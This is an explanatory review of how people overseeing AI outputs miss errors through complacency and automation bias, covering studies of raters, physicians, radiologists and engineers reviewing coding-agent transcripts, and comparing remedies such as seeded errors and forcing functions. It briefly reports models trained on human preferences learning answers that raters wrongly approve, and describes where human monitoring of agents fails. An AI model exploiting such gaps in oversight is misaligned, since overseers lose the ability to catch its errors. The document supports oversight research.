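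The general preferences in the middle column came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions and choose the better one. Seeing two answers can help, because if they disagree, at least one is probably wrong. But a rater who can't find out which one is wrong may choose by tone or length. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. Their own raters judged outputs one at a time, so the experiment shows how training on people's choices changed the answers, but gives only indirect evidence of how people choose.

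### Adding a suggested label

Suggested labels can change ratings a lot, even when people have time to read the evidence. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to short quotes from community conversations. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. In the main experiment, the group's choices matched 40% of the labels proposed by the language model GPT-4 when people didn't see those labels, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented them.

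These people probably did read the quotes. They failed simple comprehension questions no more often than the people without suggestions, and they took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54, though part of that time went on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggested labels therefore seem to have changed how people interpreted what they read.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the themes are open to interpretation and a suggestion may remind someone of a theme they had overlooked in a list of 20. But it can change the research's conclusions. People applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotes when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions.

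The suggestions also distorted how the AI's performance was measured. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 when compared with the labels of people working alone, and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who used the second set as an answer key would conclude that the model was much better, although its labels were the same in both comparisons.

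In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had made up the incorrect figures themselves. Each table was on the same screen as its figure, with the rules for choosing the right value underneath.

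People caught 82% of misspelled or invented values and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of values that broke one of the rules. Most people evidently looked at the tables, since they caught the simpler errors. To catch the rule errors, they also had to understand, for example, whether a figure covered the whole company. Lack of knowledge also made people reject correct figures. In one table, the figure was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% accepted it.

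The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the AI label caused. But it offers some evidence that people accept suggestions to save effort. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. They also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. People with favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors, which is more consistent with automation bias than with difficulty alone. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

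### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors have more relevant knowledge than most paid raters, but wrong AI advice can affect them too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

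Physicians offered the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger.

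But the trial compared physicians who got bad advice with physicians who got good advice, and no group worked without advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from good advice helping the second group. The trial doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, or that their training failed to protect them, since all of them were trained. It also doesn't show how the errors happened. Some physicians may have stopped looking once they had a plausible diagnosis, and others may have checked a reference and still sided with ChatGPT.

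One study suggests that wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Compared with working unaided, correct AI advice made them far more likely to be right, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate. The review also reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify.

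Experience helps people resist wrong labels, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The review reports the share they rated correctly when a supposed AI suggested the right category and when it suggested the wrong one.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
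| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were looking at the images, so their errors came from what they noticed or how they weighed it. Lack of skill is a likely cause for the inexperienced radiologists, who had less basis for rejecting the suggestion. The very experienced radiologists did better but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures don't show how many cases they would have rated correctly without the suggestion.

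The three groups looked almost equally good when the suggestions were right, so only the wrong suggestions revealed how much they differed.

### Adding a critique

A critique gives a rater reasons as well as a conclusion. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to point out problems in AI-written code. These critics found more bugs than the contractors the company paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Raters who see only an answer can therefore overlook many errors, though these results don't establish what share they miss.

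The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to mark down sound code. Teams of contractors and critics found about as many real bugs as the critics did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the contractors must have filtered out some of the false criticism. A critique that names a supposed fault shows the reader where to check, as the false alarms did in *Trusting the Tool*, while an explanation of why an answer is correct does not.

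Google DeepMind has since studied which parts of an AI's assistance help raters and which mislead them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI assistant could do the same job by splitting the sentence into claims, searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. Most raters would therefore have done well to simply follow the assistant.

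The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant's verdict was right only about 60% of the time on these sentences, while unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. The researchers showed different parts of the assistant's output to nine groups and none of it to a tenth group, with about 72 people in each group.

Only one kind of help raised accuracy significantly. Raters who saw the search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. When the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, they did better than the unaided group (79.3% against 71.3%), and when it was wrong they did no worse (64.0% against 61.5%). (The unaided group's two figures don't combine to its reported 69.3%, so one of them may be slightly off.)

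Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the assistant was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy. But they did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong, which roughly cancelled out the gains. If their overall accuracy stayed near 69%, their accuracy on the assistant's mistakes must have fallen into the 40s. Showing them that the assistant had low confidence didn't prevent this drop.

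Both groups had access to the same quotations, so the harm came from the assistant's conclusions. The results don't show whether those conclusions stopped people from reading the quotations or led them to discount what they read. The results also aren't clear evidence of carelessness, because the sentences were hard enough that even unaided raters often got them wrong.

One group saw two complete write-ups from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This brought the task closer to choosing between two answers. These raters did not over-rely on the assistant, but even when the assistant's usual verdict was right, they were no more accurate than the unaided group. They had about twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it.

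Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the assistant's confident verdicts and sending the rest to raters who saw only the evidence. With a majority vote among those raters, 91.3% of final ratings were right, compared with 89.3% when raters had no help. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, and many of the assisted raters had practiced in earlier rounds.

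Explanations didn't help the programmers in the assertion study either. Some saw a comment describing what the assertion checked, but even an exact comment did not significantly improve their judgments. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% with no comment, although that difference could be chance. They were significantly more confident with the incomplete comment. They also took longer, so they hadn't simply used it to avoid reading the code.

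People may still like explanations. In a small survey for *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators reported that AI-written labels and explanations cut their time by at least half and left them much less exhausted. Schroeder and colleagues measured the time rather than relying on annotators' reports and found no saving, though the suggestions in their study came without explanations.

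### Anchoring and fluent writing

A rater shows automation bias only if they give an answer extra weight, or check it less, because a machine produced it. They might also accept a wrong answer for other reasons. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value or option one sees, would affect a rater the same way if a colleague had made the suggestion. A preference for fluent text would also favor a well-written answer by a person.

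Changing only the stated source of a suggestion can help distinguish anchoring from automation bias. Schroeder and colleagues showed some people labels headed "Suggested tags" and others the same labels headed "Suggested tags from AI". Both groups adopted the labels at similarly high rates, which suggests that anchoring or the labels' plausibility mattered more than any special trust in AI. But people who saw the plain heading may have guessed that the labels came from a machine, and no group believed that they came from a person. The stated source did matter in the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues.

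The fact-checking experiment gives some evidence that anchoring is not the whole explanation. Wrong verdicts significantly reduced accuracy when they came with reasoning, but not when they were shown alone. If people were merely staying close to the first answer they saw, the verdict alone should have caused most of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy did also fall with the verdict alone, though, and the groups may have been too small for that drop to reach significance.

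The effect of fluency is harder to isolate. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by showing one group of raters a wrong answer in a clumsy style and another group the same answer in a polished style, and telling half of each group that a person wrote it. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that fluency isn't a complete explanation. Their model wrote less readable programs than it had before training, but raters approved more of them because they passed the raters' tests.

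### Long rating sessions

There is little evidence that people become complacent over many hours of rating AI outputs. In the emissions study, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. They may have sped up because they became less careful or because they had learned the rules. The first three tables, which were the same for everyone, may also have been slower to read. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy.

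Beck and colleagues also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This did not clearly affect how many later errors people caught. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were correct, so some may not have noticed the early errors.

Rating quality can decline even when no AI is involved. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, without seeing any suggested labels. They marked each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, or used one of two further labels for unclear cases. Over the project, their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

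The students also gave the same label in longer runs, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run grew slightly, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. If the dataset's final labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6.

Working faster does not seem to have caused the students' agreement to fall. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had leveled off. They agreed almost perfectly on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and much less on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. But they also spread the later batches over more days, during a busier part of the university term, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue. A similar decline among people reviewing AI suggestions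 would not by itself show that the suggestions had made them complacent.

Raters can also improve with practice. When Jain and colleagues tested their pool of raters again in a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, although weaker raters may have dropped out. The quoted evidence no longer helped significantly on the 280 hard sentences. Seeing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall than having no help, because they had more correct judgments of their own to abandon when they followed it.

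## Do remedies for one failure work on the other?

Researchers have tested very few remedies on both failures. The clearest comparisons come from Skitka's simulated flights, where the panel could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, so a single session measured omission and commission errors in the same people. In that simulation, making people answer for their accuracy reduced both kinds of error. Teaching them about automation bias reduced only commission errors, and adding a second person reduced neither. (Omission errors are an imperfect measure of complacency, but most of these studies offer nothing better.)

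A remedy can get people to open the evidence, help them understand it, or make them give it more weight. Failing to open the evidence can lead to either kind of error, so remedies that get people to open it have the best chance of working on both failures. Remedies that only change how people weigh evidence can't help someone who never looked at it.

### Answering for the result

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to account for their performance in simulated flights. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their responses made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for another part of the job, such as steering, did not have this effect.

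This is the best evidence that one remedy can work on both failures. It also fits the earlier finding that students made more errors of both kinds if they felt the panel relieved them of responsibility. Accountability probably reduced both errors by making students look at the gauges or the map, where a glance was enough to show whether the panel was right. Accountability would do much less for a rater who looks up the tax rule but can't interpret it.

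Other studies of accountability have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable in the experiment with the false fire warning, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, and professional pilots may feel accountable whatever an experimenter tells them.

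Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, varied how strongly their instructions stressed engagement and accountability. Participants ran a simulated industrial process and dealt with several routine faults. Then their diagnostic aid failed just as another fault occurred. They handled this fault significantly worse, and the instructions made comparatively little difference.

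Accountability did better in a simulated combat task with 52 students, described in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Students made more identification errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people plenty of reason to doubt it, and accountability may work mainly by getting people to act on doubts they already have. That would explain why it did so little when a dependable aid failed for the first time, which is the harder case for someone overseeing a good coding agent.

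BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of AI-assisted hiring in which showing people less-aggregated scores helped, but telling them they were responsible for the decision did not. A single overall score hides the evidence behind it, so separate scores may have made checking easier, whereas the reminder of responsibility only gave people a reason to check.

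### Being told to check

Skitka tested several other remedies in one experiment with 144 students. A third of the crews were told that they could check the panel's instructions, and another third were told that they must. The rest were told to check and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the panel.

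Neither the training nor the "Verify" prompt significantly changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of a possible six. Commission errors averaged 3.84 out of six among participants told they could check, 3.31 among those told they must, and 2.59 among those taught about the errors. The prompt made no difference to commission errors either.

One possible reason the lesson helped with only one kind of error is that a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to apply it. A student who sees the instruction "press this button" can remember that such instructions are sometimes wrong. When the panel fails to report an event, nothing on it reminds the student to look at the gauges, so the student has to keep the lesson in mind the whole time.

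The evidence for the lesson is weaker than Skitka's report suggests. If the three training groups were equal in size, the report's averages and spreads imply a test statistic of about 3.8, but it gives 12.8. Even at 3.8, the difference between the group taught about the errors and the group given ordinary training would be unlikely to arise by chance. The smaller difference between the group taught about the errors and the group told to verify could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that explaining the bias works better than firmly telling people to check.

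A single result like this one may not hold in a second test. In *Trusting the Tool*, the best instruction for making language models doubt false assurances raised their accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but the gain did not replicate on new code.

In the experiment reported in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), half of the crews were pairs, in which a "co-pilot" helped to monitor the displays. Pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error. If each person had missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both members of a pair would have missed only about 10% of them.

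The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilots could press the buttons. Each person may also have left some of the monitoring to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. A second code reviewer who is busy and sees the same passing tests may add as little as the co-pilots did. Two reviewers who decide separately before comparing answers would be closer to two independent checks, but Skitka did not test that arrangement.

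### Returning to manual work

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people briefly take back an automated task. Participants did the three-task flight simulation for three half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. Halfway through, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, and a second group did so only if they had been monitoring badly. After the routine resumed, both groups caught more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

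Ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half is fairly little time to spend for better monitoring. But the experiment tested only unannounced failures, not whether people would also become better at rejecting wrong advice. If people accept wrong advice because they lack skill, manual work might help, since doing a job by hand preserves the knowledge needed to recognize a wrong answer. It is less clear how it would help someone who recognizes that an answer is wrong and accepts it anyway.

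The equivalent for the engineer would be to occasionally do an upgrade without the agent, including the security checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends similar measures, such as preserving overseers' skills in the underlying work and rotating overseers to protect their attention. It bases these recommendations on earlier research and does not test them.

Another approach leaves the automation running and trains people to divide their attention better. In attention-priority training, people practice several tasks at once while an instructor changes which one matters most, so they learn to shift attention deliberately. Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of Skill from a Computer Game Trainer to Flight*, found that after about ten hours of this training on a computer game, Israeli flight cadets flew better than cadets who had not had it.

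There is much less evidence that this training helps people catch an automated system's mistakes than that it helps them fly better. It could plausibly help people who supervise several agents, since complacency in the flight simulations appeared when tasks competed for attention. It would probably not reduce automation bias in raters who judge one answer at a time, because they have no competing task.

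### Seeded errors and airport screening

Airport security has long used seeded errors to keep screeners attentive. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn that it was a test whether or not they spot it.

Rare targets are hard to find even without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, could reduce misses when targets became rare again. This seems to work largely by making people readier to report a target, so it probably also produces more false alarms.

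Seeding could weaken the loop that makes people careless. If a coding agent makes one serious mistake in 300 tasks and the company seeds a fault into one task in 50, about one task in 43 will contain a fault for the overseer to catch. The overseer also learns of each seeded fault they miss, which often doesn't happen with real ones. The company must be able to remove every seeded fault before release, even if nobody caught it.

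It is less clear what overseers would learn from a program of seeded faults. In the AutoCAMS experiments, training on one kind of failure did not seem to make people more careful about the other. A seeding program should therefore include both faults that no summary or monitor mentions and faults that come with a false assurance. The airport research does not test this, because its targets came with no automated advice. Overseers may also learn to recognize the seeded faults, as people do with phishing tests at work, without getting better at finding others.

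### Giving people less to review

All these measures take time, and people with too much to review have none to spare. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs to review in a period, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the total time that reviewers have. If an engineer has only two hours for transcripts that take nearly seven hours to read, careful review can cover fewer than a third of them, and no amount of training will change that.

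Naito cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid. Searching less resembles complacency and granting more patents resembles automation bias, so time pressure might worsen both. But these examiners were not reviewing the output of an automated system.

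Naito argues that if the load keeps growing, hiring reviewers only delays the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by about 2.6 years (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2). Naito proposes capping the amount of work that enters review. The model is theoretical, and Naito has not calibrated its hypothesized limit on capacity. It is also aimed at institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anyone can submit work. A company that runs its own agents can limit the load more easily by giving them fewer tasks or reserving careful review for the risky ones.

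### Showing how far to trust an answer

Some remedies try to help people judge which outputs to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence, which changed with the situation.

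Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence in its advice had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy better. Unlike an overall reliability figure, a changing confidence figure helps pilots see when to doubt the aid's advice.

The same idea failed in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where raters who saw that the AI assistant had low confidence still followed its wrong verdicts. Feedback may explain the difference. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice soon feels the aircraft behave badly and can try the opposite response, while a rater gets no such signal. The raters also saw the assistant's reasoning, which may have outweighed the low confidence score.

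Neither experiment measured complacency. A confidence display could make it worse, since it gives people a reason not to check outputs shown with high confidence.

Explanations are supposed to help people recognize errors, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation. Participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, and the researchers varied how much effort the maze and the explanation required. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reports that in five studies with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

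An explanation is therefore useful to the extent that it makes the advice easier to check. A quotation of the exact rule, with a link to the source, would make the tax answer easier for the rater to check. A fluent paragraph about why the answer follows from the rule might be no easier to verify than the answer itself. These experiments concern advice people have already been given, so they do not show whether explanations help anyone notice a problem that the AI never mentioned.

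### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. It may delay the answer, show it only on request, or require people to decide for themselves first. Bucinca, Malaya and Gajos compared these designs with ordinary explanations in an online experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021).

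The forcing designs reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people using them were correct 27% of the time on one measure, compared with 8% for people who got explanations, but they were still wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The 27% covers several forcing designs, so it doesn't show how well deciding first works by itself.

Deciding first could change two of the three factors. Raters who must answer before seeing the grader's verdict have to look up the tax rule or guess, so more of them should open the evidence. They then have their own view to compare with the verdict, but they may still give it up, as many players did in the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues when an AI disagreed.

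Later evidence on forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition", the motivation to engage in effortful thinking. Bucinca and colleagues had found that forcing helped people high in this motivation more. This is a problem if people who dislike effortful thinking are also the ones who check least, because they need forcing most.

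The type of task may matter too. A few moments of thought can reveal the right answer to a nutrition problem, but predicting whether a patient will become violent is hard however long one thinks. In that case, a forced first judgment may be little better than a guess, and it may be reasonable to replace it with the AI's answer. *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, urges some caution about claims that a small nudge to think has a big effect.

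People also dislike being forced to think. *To Trust or to Think* found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. Overseers may therefore switch off the most effective design, as many users of coding agents have done with approval prompts.

### A substitute for long transcripts

The engineer with the 300-step transcript can't easily decide before seeing the agent's work. A rater can try to answer a single question, such as whether the answer about tax law is right, before seeing the verdict. The engineer has hundreds of small questions to answer, and doesn't know to ask most of them until after reading the transcript. The nearest equivalent would be to do the upgrade by hand and compare the results, which would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

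Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical version in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who used an AI to help with writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and three of the four groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One group was asked what the plan assumed, another was asked how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third was asked both.

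Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Combining them with "what if" questions seemed ineffective or even harmful. People nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organization that chose its remedy by asking its overseers could pick the less effective one.

Questions about a plan can expose a bad plan, but not a mistake in carrying out a good one, which is what the engineer has to find. The engineer would need questions about what might go wrong during the work, and could write them down before opening the transcript or its summary. For the payment upgrade, the engineer might ask whether the agent weakened a security check, charged a customer twice or wrote card numbers to a log. The engineer would then note what evidence would reveal each problem, such as any change to the security settings, and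 search the transcript for it.

This substitute addresses the most common failure in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, not testing for the risk that mattered. It might also work on both complacency and automation bias. The engineer has a reason to open step 212 even though nothing flagged it. The engineer has also decided in advance that a disabled security check is unacceptable, which should make a reassuring explanation less persuasive. The idea still needs to be tested with real transcripts.

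A written list can also make a check seem complete when it isn't. In an early experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, a language model judged 30 pairs of functions, each made up of a flawed version and a repaired one. It judged 11 pairs correctly when it had facts from a code-analysis program, but only five or six when the same facts came as a checklist. The score fell because the model declared more functions safe once it had finished the list. People may not behave like this model, and 30 pairs are few. Still, an engineer who has crossed off three risks could easily conclude that the upgrade is safe when a fourth is the problem.

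Random checks are a poor way to fill that gap within a single transcript. If only one of 300 steps is faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 10% chance of including it. Asking a colleague to write a separate list would probably be more useful, provided neither reviewer sees the other's list or the agent's summary before writing their own.

### Remedies that may exchange one failure for the other

A summary can reduce one failure but cause the other, because it makes a long transcript manageable but people can rely on it instead of the evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned transcript display that left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Automated flags can also help people find some faults while making them less careful about unflagged work.

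Confidence scores carry the same risk, because their value depends on how often the AI is wrong when it is confident, and an overseer who reads only the unsure outputs never sees those errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is confident about 900 of 1,000 outputs and wrong on 2% of those, and is unsure about the other 100 and wrong on 30% of them. That makes 18 errors among the confident outputs and 30 among the unsure ones. An overseer who skims everything and catches 40% of errors would find about 19. One who reads only the unsure outputs but catches 80% of the errors there would find 24. If the AI were instead wrong on 4% of its confident outputs, the first overseer would find about 26 errors and the second would still find 24.

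To avoid trading one failure for the other, a company could use automation to show people where to look without giving them a conclusion. The fact-checking experiment supports this, because quoted evidence helped raters while verdicts with reasoning misled them. A monitor of a coding agent could likewise show the edit to the security settings next to the user's original request, without a verdict on the edit. The company would still need someone to read a random sample of complete, unflagged tasks, because a monitor can direct attention only to what it has detected.

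Even remedies that add effort to one part of a task can reduce it in another. If forcing a rater to decide first doubles the time per answer and the quota stays the same, the rater must save the time elsewhere, perhaps by no longer looking up rules. This effect would not appear in an experiment that gives everyone as long as they need.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes one of these remedies a legal requirement. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. This rule applies to systems such as those that screen job applicants, but ordinarily not to a coding agent that upgrades a shop's software.

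Under the 2024 text of the Act, these rules apply from August 2, 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so the duty may bind a particular system later than the 2024 text provides.

Skitka's lesson about errors is the closest experimental match to the awareness that Article 14 describes. It gives the provision some support, since students taught about the bias made about a third fewer commission errors than those given ordinary training. But they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the lesson didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. They were also tested shortly after the lesson, whereas someone who screens job applicants may have to remember theirs for years.

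General warnings have worked less well, and many people in the AutoCAMS experiments skipped necessary checks despite them. Alberdi et al. argue that organizations using alerting systems tend to favor training and changes in procedure, although these do not address all the causes of apparent over-reliance. A radiologist may know about automation bias and still take the absence of a computer's mark as evidence that a spot is harmless.

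Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The monitoring requirement comes closer to addressing complacency, which the Act does not name. Because the Act requires systems to be designed to allow this oversight, a provider could go beyond a warning and build in links to evidence or a way to seed errors. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

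A provider could also do the minimum and add a notice telling people to beware of automation bias. Skitka's "Verify" prompt was roughly that kind of notice, and it had no measurable effect. Naito identifies another gap in the law, which presumes that reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each job application can be fully aware of automation bias and still have no time to act on it.

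### How the remedies compare

In the table, "transfer" means that a remedy for one failure also reduces the other. The first eight remedies are mainly meant to get people to open the evidence, the next two are meant to help them judge it, and the last three affect both steps.

| Remedy | Effect on complacency | Effect on automation bias | Strength of evidence | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
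| Answering for accuracy or overall performance | Fewer omission errors among students; little effect when an aid first failed | Fewer commission errors among students; no significant effect on pilots | Mixed | Shown in one experiment |
| Orders or prompts to verify | No effect found | No effect found | Limited: one experiment | No benefit to transfer |
| A second crew member | No effect found | No effect found | Limited: one experiment with busy co-pilots | No benefit to transfer |
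| Experiencing failures in training | More watching after missed alarms | More checking after wrong diagnoses | Moderate: small experiments | Largely refuted |
| Periodic manual work | More automation failures caught | Untested | Limited: one experiment | Untested |
| Attention-priority training | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Untested | Weak | Untested |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Fewer rare targets missed in visual search | Unclear | Moderate for search, weak for AI oversight | Untested; training results suggest a need for both kinds of error |
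| Limiting the volume of work | Probably more checking | Unclear | Weak: theory and patent examination | Untested |
| Confidence displays | Untested; may reduce checking of confident outputs | Helped pilots with icing, did not protect raters | Mixed | Untested |
| Explanations | Untested | Help when they make checking easier than doing the task | Moderate: several experiments | Untested |
| Learning about automation bias | No effect on omission errors | About a third fewer commission errors | Limited: one experiment | Refuted in that experiment |
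| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Untested for monitoring | Helped with nutrition decisions, failed with psychiatric ones | Mixed | Untested |
| Questioning a plan's assumptions or listing risks first | Untested | Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance in writing tasks; risk lists untested | Limited: one experiment | Untested |
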